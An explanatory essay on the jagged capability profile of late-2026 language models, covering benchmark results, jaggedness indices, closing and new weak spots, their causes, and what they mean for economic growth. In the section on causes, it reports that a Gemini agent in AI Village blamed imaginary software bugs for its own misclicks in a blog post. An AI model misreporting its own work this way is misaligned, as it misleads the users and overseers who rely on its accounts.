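# Uneven AI competence and whether it is enough to transform the economy

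## What uneven AI competence is, and what would count as economic transformation

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, and now also from images and code, and carry out requests made in ordinary language. Their competence is uneven in a way that a person's is not. A model may prove a hard theorem but miscount the mugs in a photograph, a mistake that a person capable of the proof would almost never make. Researchers and journalists call such systems *jagged*, a word that comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. The unevenness matters for the economy because most work consists of many activities that depend on one another. A machine that does nine of them very well and the tenth badly may still need a person to work with it. Some people who study this expect the weak spots to hold back everything else, and others expect firms to reorganise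 work around them or developers to fix them.

A system's *capability profile* is the set of its performance levels across many different tasks. The profile is *jagged* if its strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from the human pattern. Unevenness alone isn't enough, since everyone is better at some things than at others. A pocket calculator is also uneven, because it beats any human at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but its limits surprise no one. Language models attempt nearly any task, including ones no one specifically trained them for, and their success at one task is a poor guide to their performance on a similar one that looks just as hard.

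### Expert feats and elementary errors in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test made up only of easy questions. They started from the recent achievements of leading models, which include gold-medal performance at the world finals of the main university programming contest and a reported computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. They then asked such models questions like what colour the third letter of each word on a neon sign is, or how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies got these wrong.

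The test has 544 prompts in families of four, each made up of a seed question and three close variants. On a single attempt, the five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly. Kelly and colleagues also applied a harsher standard, under which a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts. The same five models passed an average of 85.8 percent of families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that by this standard OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 18, at 92.4 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent.

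Faisal also gives a human figure, and it complicates the picture. The people who checked the questions averaged 90.8 percent on one attempt, several points below the best models. So the best models are not worse than people at these questions on average, and what is odd about them is how their errors are distributed. Astra got 97.8 percent of single answers right. If its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70 percent of the time ($0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$), but it did so for 92 percent of families. Its errors must therefore bunch up in a small number of families, while elsewhere it hardly errs at all. Many of the bad spots are visual: across all the models, 73 percent of wrong answers were failures of visual perception. (The human figure covers single attempts only, so it leaves open how people would do on the 16-answer standard.)

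These scores don't measure how often models fail at easy things in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models had failed. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five slightly older models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a wrong answer would look absurd. The scores do show that in late November 2026 the leading models still got some easy questions wrong.

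Some failures are more consistent than that. In October, the AI company Elorian announced a picture-understanding test in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). One example shows a photograph of library shelves and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered wrongly on all three tries. Elorian chose which example to show, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so this question may no longer be a problem. But the wider weakness seems unlikely to have gone, given the Google results a few weeks later.

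### From Moravec to the consultants

Researchers noticed uneven AI competence long before language models. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving had evolved over a far longer time than abstract thought, so they feel effortless to people but are harder to engineer.

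Moravec argued that reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement. The visual errors of 2026 fit that distinction fairly well. But a management consultant's work is almost entirely reasoning, and AI competence turned out to be uneven there too.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's consultants below management level. The working paper came out in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026. The experiment used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, which is several generations behind the systems above, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do today.

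Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus short videos and documents on how to prompt it well. The bottom 5 percent of performers lost a recognition that counts towards the annual bonus, and supervisors heard about the top 20 percent.

About half of the consultants (385) got work that the researchers had found in pretests to be within GPT-4's ability. These consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch in 18 subtasks, such as proposing ten ideas, segmenting the market, drafting a press release and writing an inspirational memo to employees. The other 373 got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential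 for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus prompting materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe launch (within GPT-4's ability)** | | | |
| Quality, graded 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Subtasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last subtask | 84 | 61 | 65 |
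| **Brand case (outside GPT-4's ability)** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Coherence of the argument, graded 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe launch, AI helped on every measure. Averaged over the two AI groups, quality rose by about 32 percent, and the consultants completed 12.2 percent more subtasks and worked 25.1 percent faster. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31 percent, compared with 11 percent for those in the top half.

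On the brand case, the share of correct recommendations was on average 19 percentage points lower with AI than without it. (The abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative drop is closer to 23 percent.) GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet figures properly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants followed it and recommended the wrong brand. The group with prompting materials did worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, though that difference is only marginally significant. Perhaps the most worrying result, in the coherence row, is that graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations better argued, even when those recommendations were wrong.

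The brand case is a single task, and the researchers had searched for one that skilled people would reliably do better than the AI. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor on the team, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that such a task had not been easy to find, even in 2023. The experiment therefore shows that access to AI can make experts worse at a realistic piece of their own work, but not how often that happens.

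The word "jagged" spread mostly through Mollick and Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI developer, according to Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Toner, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a conference talk). In 2024 Karpathy advised people to use language models where they are good, watch for "jagged edges" and keep a human involved. By April 2025 Mollick was writing about "Jagged AGI" (reposted by the software developer and blogger Willison, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do whatever people can. Mollick suggested that a system could be superhuman in enough areas to change how people work while remaining too unreliable to use without human expertise.

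The meaning of "frontier" has shifted slightly. For Dell'Acqua and colleagues, it separates tasks where AI helps a person from tasks where it makes that person's work worse. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* instead defines it by the AI's own strengths and weaknesses relative to human performance, which is now the usual sense. The two definitions can classify the same task differently. For example, a consultant who knew exactly where GPT-4 was weak would not have done worse on the brand case by having access to it.

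### Steps, tasks and jobs

Arguments about automation often go wrong over what AI is supposed to automate. The consultant's work helps define the terms.

A *step* is the smallest unit of work, such as opening the brand spreadsheet, reading one interview, or calculating one growth rate. A *task* is one or more steps that someone asks one person or system to complete, such as the brand recommendation. A *job* is the bundle of tasks that a firm assigns to one worker. A junior consultant's job might include working on brand cases and launch plans, interviewing the client's staff, and sitting in meetings where the client changes its mind. *End-to-end automation* means that machines complete a whole job or project and no person does or approves any part of it.

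The last definition is deliberately strict. If a partner at the firm spends five minutes reading the final recommendation before it goes to the client, the project is not automated end to end, even if little labour is left in it. The partner might not catch a mistake in that time, since the wrong recommendations in the experiment were so well argued.

The brand case also shows why it matters to distinguish steps from tasks. GPT-4 could do most of the steps, but it failed to reconcile the interviews with the figures, and that one failure made the whole recommendation wrong. Instead of handing over the whole task, the consultants could have read the interviews themselves and given GPT-4 the arithmetic and the drafting.

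### Useful, able to replace a worker, able to transform the economy

Evidence that bears on one of these claims regularly turns up in support of another, and they are quite far apart.

Usefulness is the easiest to establish. A 2023 model made elite consultants faster and better at a realistic product launch, and that is sufficient.

Replacing a worker takes much more than doing some of their tasks, because the system has to handle the whole job, including the awkward parts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead Epoch's own index of general capability. One research organisation is a narrow sample, and a system can fall short of an employee and still be worth a lot of money. But the result is a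 reason not to infer from a benchmark ranking that a model can replace a worker.

Toner's example of a job that is awkward for AI is that of a colleague who manages her centre's finances. The work involves several clumsy university web portals, guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to call when something needs an exception. Toner says none of this is the peak of human intellect, but it is very hard to write down and paste into a model. She thinks lasting jaggedness is compatible with severe disruption in the short run, and also with AI that eventually beats people at most or all things.

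*Economic transformation* here means a lasting rise in growth to far above its historical rate. The usual benchmark is the United States, where output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for about 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer. At that rate, output per person doubles every 35 years. A lasting rise to three times that rate, for example, would count as transformation, and output per person would then double every 12 years.

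Published definitions of transformative AI differ in how much change they require and of what kind. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2016 that AI is transformative if it brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a test of historical importance, so AI could meet it through war or politics without much effect on growth. Tom Davidson, writing for the same organisation in 2021, defined "explosive growth" as growth in gross world product of at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 percent a year, the world economy would double in under three years. Growth of 6 percent a year sustained for decades would be unprecedented in American history but still far below Davidson's threshold, so two people can expect the same future and disagree about whether AI will be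 "transformative".

Replacing workers doesn't by itself get an economy to any of these thresholds. Suppose AI did all management consulting for free. The economy would gain roughly what it now spends on consultants, plus the value of any new uses people found for free advice, but this would be a one-time gain. For growth to stay high, the gains have to keep coming, either because AI takes over more and more of the remaining work or because it speeds up the research that produces new technology. Growth models differ on how much a few slow tasks would hold that back.

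A one-time gain can also be hard to tell from a transformation while it is happening. If AI added 20 percent to output per person over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, annual growth would be about 3.9 percent for that decade and then return to 2 percent. The gain would equal about nine years of ordinary growth. Anyone looking at the statistics in year five would see growth at nearly twice its historical rate, but could not tell from that figure alone whether it would last.

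## How unevenness is measured and whether it is shrinking

Whether AI brings a one-time gain or a lasting one depends partly on what happens to its weak spots. If they are shrinking, a system that needs a person's help today may not need it in a few years. Single examples can't show whether they are shrinking, because someone will probably always find a question that a model gets wrong. Detecting a trend requires a measure that can be applied in the same way to successive models.

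### An index of jaggedness

In January 2026 a group at Google DeepMind proposed one. The method that Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe has four steps:

1. Choose a list of abilities. It can come from psychology (memory, reasoning), from practical skills (coding, writing) or from records of what people use AI for.
2. Choose the people to compare the model with, either adults in general or experts in each task.
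3. For each task $i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ from the model's score $x_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The result is a z-score, which gives the model's distance from the average person in units of how much people typically differ. Cap it at some limit $C$, for example 3, in both directions:
$$z'_i = \max\left(-C, \min\left(C, \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$
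4. Take the standard deviation of the capped z-scores across all $N$ tasks. This is the jaggedness index $J$:
$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

The cap stops one extremely superhuman score, like a calculator's at arithmetic, from outweighing all the others. $J$ is 0 if the model is equally far from the human average on every task, so a model that is two standard deviations below the human average on every task counts as perfectly smooth.

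Measures of unevenness depend heavily on which abilities they include. Psychology supplies a list of ten to twenty, but it is unclear whether a model that does well on them also does well at practical work. Practical skills are closer to jobs, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them, and anyone who shortens it has to decide what to leave out. Records of actual use are closest to the economy, but they lag behind what models can do.

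Morris and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two Google models and two benchmarks, AIME (a school mathematics contest marked out of 15) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles).

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| AIME z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
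| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index $J$ | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two z-scores, which is $(1.99 + 1.02)/2 \approx 1.50$ for the older model and $(2.29 - 0.47)/2 = 0.91$ for the newer one. Gemini's scores became more even because it improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

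Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It is weak evidence of a trend, both because the sample is tiny and because scores on the tests have a ceiling. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to full marks on the AIME, so its mathematics score had almost no room to rise, while its puzzle score had plenty of room. A model with perfect scores on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a $J$ of about 0.47. As models approach perfect scores on both tests, their $J$ will therefore approach 0.47, regardless of how their abilities change in areas that neither test covers.

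The two baselines also describe different people. Only students who did well in an earlier contest take the AIME, whereas the puzzle figures are for people in general. Most adults would probably score close to zero on the AIME, which would put both models at the cap of 3 and raise $J$ to 2.01 and 1.26. $J$ would still fall from one model to the next, but its level would depend heavily on which people were used as the baseline.

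### Ability profiles and the general factor

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already provided a broader profile. It scored AI on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of human test results. Each ability was worth up to 10 points, with full marks for matching a well-educated adult and nothing extra for doing better.

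| Ability (points out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

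Seven abilities improved and three did not change. The standard deviation of the points, calculated as for $J$, rises from 2.7 for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5. By this profile, models became slightly more uneven between 2023 and 2025, whereas in the Gemini example they became smoother. Part of the rise is mechanical, since the scores of a model that is near zero on most abilities cannot vary much. The two results suggest that an index of spread tends to rise as models move up from the lowest scores on a set of tests and fall as they reach the highest.

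The most striking entry is the zero for storing memories, which covers learning new things from recent experience and remembering them, as employees do in the first week of a job.

The profile is out of date. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to score higher, especially on memory, when run in software that lets it act as an agent.

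Epoch AI has much more data, and its findings look at first like evidence against jaggedness. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put models in exactly the same order. The median was still 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, a method that looks for the few weighted sums of scores, or components, that account for most of the variation. The first component, in which all the main benchmarks have positive weights, accounted for about half the variance, and most of the rest looked like noise. A weak second component favoured models that are good at long computer tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that ranked highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude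 models.

But these statistics compare models only with one another. If every model read clocks worse than a child, but better models read them slightly better, clock reading could correlate perfectly with general ability while every model remained uneven by human standards. Epoch points out that the range of model dates also inflates the correlations. One benchmark includes models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Other analyses have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three with another from the same year that found one.

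The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into the first problem when it tried to place people on Epoch's scale. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles like ARC-AGI and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single score can rank these people and models correctly on both tests, so the lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each model and each of nine groups of people four separate scores.

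In late August 2026 the best models outperformed every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but trailed experts. On long computer tasks they were about level with a "skilled generalist". The tests for long tasks include the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI real freelance projects. These placements are shaky. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the lab had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of its ten runs, the best models were still below the average person on puzzles.

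None of these measures shows whether success on one task predicts success on a similar one, which may be what users care about most. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 50 computer-generated betting games that models are very unlikely to have seen before. The researchers scored the games on five kinds of complexity, such as how much a good move depends on what happens later, and fitted a smooth relationship between those scores and each model's strength. They then measured how far each model's results departed from the fit, after removing noise. A model with large departures plays one game well and a similar game badly.

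Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, scored 0.35, while the leading models of April 2026 scored between 0.08 and 0.12. On this measure, stronger models are much more predictable, at least at betting games. The September models, including GPT-6 Astra, faced too few opponents for precise figures.

### What happened to the known weak spots

The other way to look for a trend is to take weaknesses that people complained about between 2023 and 2025 and check how much of each remains in late 2026.

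Arithmetic is no longer one of them. GPT-4 got 4 points out of 10 for mathematics in the profile above, and GPT-5 got all 10 in a category that includes arithmetic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

Models have probably also stopped miscounting letters, as they notoriously did in 2024 with the r's in "strawberry". The evidence for this is more indirect. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, which covers recognising letters. Models still struggle with letters in pictures, as in the neon-sign questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

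Visual puzzles show the most dramatic change. The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that ordinary people can do and that AI finds hard. On the first set, ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41 percent, and by November 2026 the leading models scored 98.5 percent. The newest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. On the ARC Prize leaderboard, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 percent on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent on 2 September.

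ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. However, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first compared models with the second-best human player on each level, which is a harder standard than the median.

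Only the strongest models have overcome this weakness. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines on 5 November, scores 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A firm that picks a cheaper model may get weaknesses that the leading models overcame months earlier.

AI models are getting better at reading clocks quickly, but they still do worse than people. ClockBench, a test that Alek Safar launched in September 2025, has 180 pictures of analogue clocks. People read 89.1 percent of them correctly, and the best model at the time read 13.3 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the best model at 50.1 percent, and by September 2026 the figure was 66.7 percent, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). Scores depend a great deal on which clocks a test uses. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports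 that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 54.8 percent on an earlier test that mixed clocks with other dials.

Memory is harder to classify because developers have mostly worked around models' limits. OpenAI's coding agent now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier sessions. Such workarounds can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. Morris and colleagues compare a model without tools to people without tools, and they accept that tools could change the comparison substantially. Good notes will often be enough for a week-long project, but it is less clear that they replace what a colleague learns over several years.

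Running a shop is the weakness with the least clear record. In 2025 one of Anthropic's models ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money. Newer models did better in a follow-up, but staff could still talk them into bad deals. Tests of office work are probably the closest recent evidence, since they also involve many small decisions and incomplete information. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4 percent on one such test, AutomationBench, against 18.1 percent for GPT-5.6, which came out less than two months earlier. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, models must go through a client's records, spot what the client missed and prepare the tax work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8 percent of attempts, and Astra passes 4.8 percent. The pass mark is strict (95 percent of the marking scheme), and Surge sells training data to AI developers, so it has some interest in showing that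 gaps remain. Even so, these scores are very low for models that already do well on nearly all hard mathematics tests.

Researchers have meanwhile documented new weak spots, many of them visual:

- *Lost in Motion* (2026) found in April that models which could read a gauge at rest often lost track once the reading began to change. GPT-5.4 followed the movement in one example, and in another every model failed.
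- *It's Always 10:10* (2026) asked image generators for clocks showing particular times. In a pilot with 52 models, 41 percent of the readable images had every clock at ten past ten, the time that watch advertisements usually show. A few models wrote the requested time on the dial as text and left the hands at 10:10.
- Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests the interpretation of scientific images. In November the best model, a version of Gemini 4, answered correctly on all three tries for 64 percent of the tasks. More effort did not reliably help: Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol for nearly the same score.

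Most people would also fail on the scientific images, so that result shows a weakness but not much unevenness. The results on gauges and clocks are closer to the original puzzle of AI that does expert work but makes elementary errors.

### Will growing ability cover the gaps?

The writer Tomas Pueyo thinks the weak spots will stop mattering. In a diagram that spread widely on X, he showed AI's abilities expanding while the range of human ability stays roughly fixed. AI may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but if it eventually runs one better than any person does, that relative weakness won't matter in practice.

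Mollick replied in his late 2025 One Useful Thing essay, *The Shape of AI*, that the frontier may be so jagged that AI becomes extremely capable without ever quite covering what people do. His main example is memory, where the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues had shown almost no gains despite rapid ones in reading, mathematics and reasoning. He thinks this problem might prove harder to solve than researchers expected, but he does not claim that any particular weakness will last. He argues that developers concentrate on whatever is holding a system back, so a gap can close suddenly, as when better image generation made AI-written slides much more useful. So far, though, each such jump has left other tasks that need people.

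The jaggedness index can't resolve this dispute, because it measures the spread of scores and the dispute is about the lowest ones. Suppose a model has z-scores of 0.5 and −1.5 on two tasks and its successor has 2.5 and 0.5. $J$ is 1.0 for both, but the first model is worse than the average person at one of the tasks and the successor is better at both, as in Pueyo's scenario. In the Google example, Gemini 3 Pro was already better than the average person on both benchmarks, and its value of $J$ has no bearing on that.

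The evidence on individual weaknesses supports Pueyo wherever someone has turned the weakness into a test with clear answers. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to nearly full marks within months, and models closed most of their gap in clock reading in a year. Mollick's best evidence is now work like the tax cases, where the model has to notice what is missing because the client may not know.

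Counts of closed gaps and counts of newly found gaps both come from biased samples. Developers hear about famous weaknesses and work on them, so those probably close faster than obscure ones, and counting closed gaps makes models look better than they are. Test-makers look for tasks that models still fail, as Kelly and colleagues did, so new tests will keep finding weak spots even if there are fewer each year. Counting these new gaps therefore makes models look worse than they are.

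How much the bias matters depends on why benchmark scores rise together. In what Epoch's essay calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives everything, so improvement on the tested weaknesses carries over to the untested ones. In a "contingent" world, developers improve each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them. The essay takes the Claude component as slight 2025 evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the contingent reading is right, gaps that no one has noticed or paid to fix could last a long time.

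Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure, but think a sufficiently advanced system might learn to overcome any deficit. They also suggest that this matters for jobs because a jagged system may mostly complement people, while a smooth one might have little effect until it becomes cheaper than they are and then replace them quickly. Testing every new model on the same set of ordinary work tasks, with scores from people of known skill for comparison, would do more to settle the dispute than any index of spread. The Policy Lab's scale for long computer tasks is a step in that direction, but its human scores are based on only a handful of measurements.

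## Why models fail at easy tasks, and whether the gaps can be closed one at a time

How long a weak spot lasts depends on its cause. If a model misreads clocks because its training data had too few pictures of them, its developer can add more. But adding examples won't help a model that fails at a job because it can't learn from a colleague's corrections. Researchers have proposed several causes, and a single failure can have more than one.

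### Thin data and awkward encodings

Developers first *pretrain* a language model by having it predict the next piece of text, over and over, across a large part of the internet. Its abilities afterwards depend on what that text covered. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* describes a talk in which Jason Wei, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, says that models translate well between the most common languages but struggle with Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and Canada with very little written text. In a 2026 talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy traces the jump in chess skill between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the training data.

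Thin data can't fully explain these failures, though. Most human translators don't know Tlingit either, and the puzzling failures are at things people learn from very little experience. The explanation is also hard to test. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that any given mistake might come from a spot that the pretraining data happened to support poorly, and that it is very difficult to work out how a model relies on that data.

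Some failures probably start with the form in which the model receives its input. Software cuts text into chunks called *tokens*, often several letters long, and replaces each with numbers. "Strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", so a model that has to count the r's must rely on what it has learned about how each chunk is spelled. Many systems cut pictures into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers, which can lose the exact position of a line or a clock hand. Toner notes that in 2024, models that got about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions right could not reliably say whether two lines crossed once or twice.

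Encoding text as tokens makes such tasks harder but not impossible. A model can write a word out one letter at a time and then count the letters. Models now mostly get the strawberry question right, even though developers, as far as outsiders know, still use tokens.

A weakness in perception can also look like a weakness in judgement. Toner describes AI Village, a project in which AI agents operate computers to pursue shared or competing goals. After a round in which the goal was to sell merchandise, Google's Gemini wrote a blog post about the bugs it said it had run into, including a "publish" button that did not respond. According to an editor's note, nearly all of these bugs were imaginary. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place without realising it, and had blamed the software.

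### Rewards for what a computer can check

After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning* (RL) to train the model further. They give the model a problem, let it try many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. A program usually has to do the scoring, because people could not grade so many attempts. An *RL environment* consists of a problem, its scoring program, and any software the model needs to use.

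This favours some kinds of work over others. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes a while to fill in and moments to check. Other problems are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check. The table compares three tasks on the five properties that Wei says make a task easy to train on.

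| Property | Contest mathematics | Reading a clock face | Business strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree which answers are good | Yes | Yes | Often not, even afterwards |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes, with an answer key | Yes | No, it can take years |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes | Yes | No, because luck and rivals affect results |
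| The check can rank answers from better to worse | Yes, by averaging over many problems | Yes, by minutes of error | Only roughly |

Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*. A model can practise a task if it can restart from scratch, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. He thinks this explains the jagged frontier, because models can surpass top experts at tasks they can practise, while for other tasks developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over from other training.

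Wei supports his law by observing that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to mark would struggle to become popular, so there are almost no hard-to-check tasks in the record for comparison. The late-2026 scores are somewhat better evidence, since GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems but passes fewer than 5 percent of attempts at realistic tax cases.

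Reading a clock face has all five of the properties Wei says make a task easy to check, and a short program could draw millions of clock faces labeled with the correct time. Yet a year after the launch of a public clock test, the best model still scored more than 20 percentage points below people. Being easy to check evidently makes a task easy to train on, but someone still has to want to do the training.

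In April 2026 Karpathy added this second condition. In a post that traeai reproduces, he asks how one system can restructure a 100,000-line program yet advise someone to walk to the car wash to get their car cleaned. He answers that market size determines what developers include in RL training, and that models do much worse on tasks outside that range. Willison (2026) quotes him explaining that programming had both advantages, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and because business customers pay so much for code that developers assign the largest share of their staff to improving it. Karpathy also wrote that he was not fully satisfied with this account.

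Sutskever suspects a less deliberate bias. He hears that every company has teams that only produce new RL environments, and he thinks they take inspiration from the public benchmarks because they want good scores on release day. If the skills carry over poorly to other tasks, a model would do very well on tests but disappoint in use. He describes asking a model to fix a bug and watching it introduce a second one. When he points that out, the model brings back the first bug.

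Sutskever also points out that in the simplest form of RL, a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it gets a single score, which is then used to judge all of them. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A *value function*, which is a running estimate of how well the model is doing, would provide similar early feedback and let models learn more from long tasks. He thinks this would make RL more efficient, but that anything it achieved could also be done without it, more slowly.

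### What nobody wrote down

Much ordinary work is easy only for someone who knows the workplace. Toner says the best case for a model is when all the relevant knowledge is already text, as with a program's source code, and a user can paste it in. Her colleague who manages the research centre's grants is at the other extreme. Toner's husband, a chemist, is somewhere in between. He builds a part for an experiment, finds that it doesn't quite work, and builds another. On her last visit, he had taped a takeaway container to the equipment. In principle an AI could advise him by video call, as an experienced colleague in Germany could have done, but she finds it hard to imagine an AI doing that well without the colleague's decades of hands-on tinkering.

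Missing context can be at least partly fixed by writing it down. How far that goes was a main point of disagreement in *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel's February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said that new engineers may need six months to understand a large code base, whereas a model gets the same understanding by reading it. He added that users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that code is unusual because the code base serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have.

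Even with perfect records, a model would still be unable to keep learning after release. Its knowledge sits in its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Developers freeze the weights before release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so a user's corrections don't change them. Products that seem to remember a user store notes in a database and feed them back to the model as text. Leaving the weights unfrozen doesn't work either, because new training tends to overwrite what the model knew before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. People also forget, but gradually, and they can keep adding to what they know, an ability researchers call *continual learning*.

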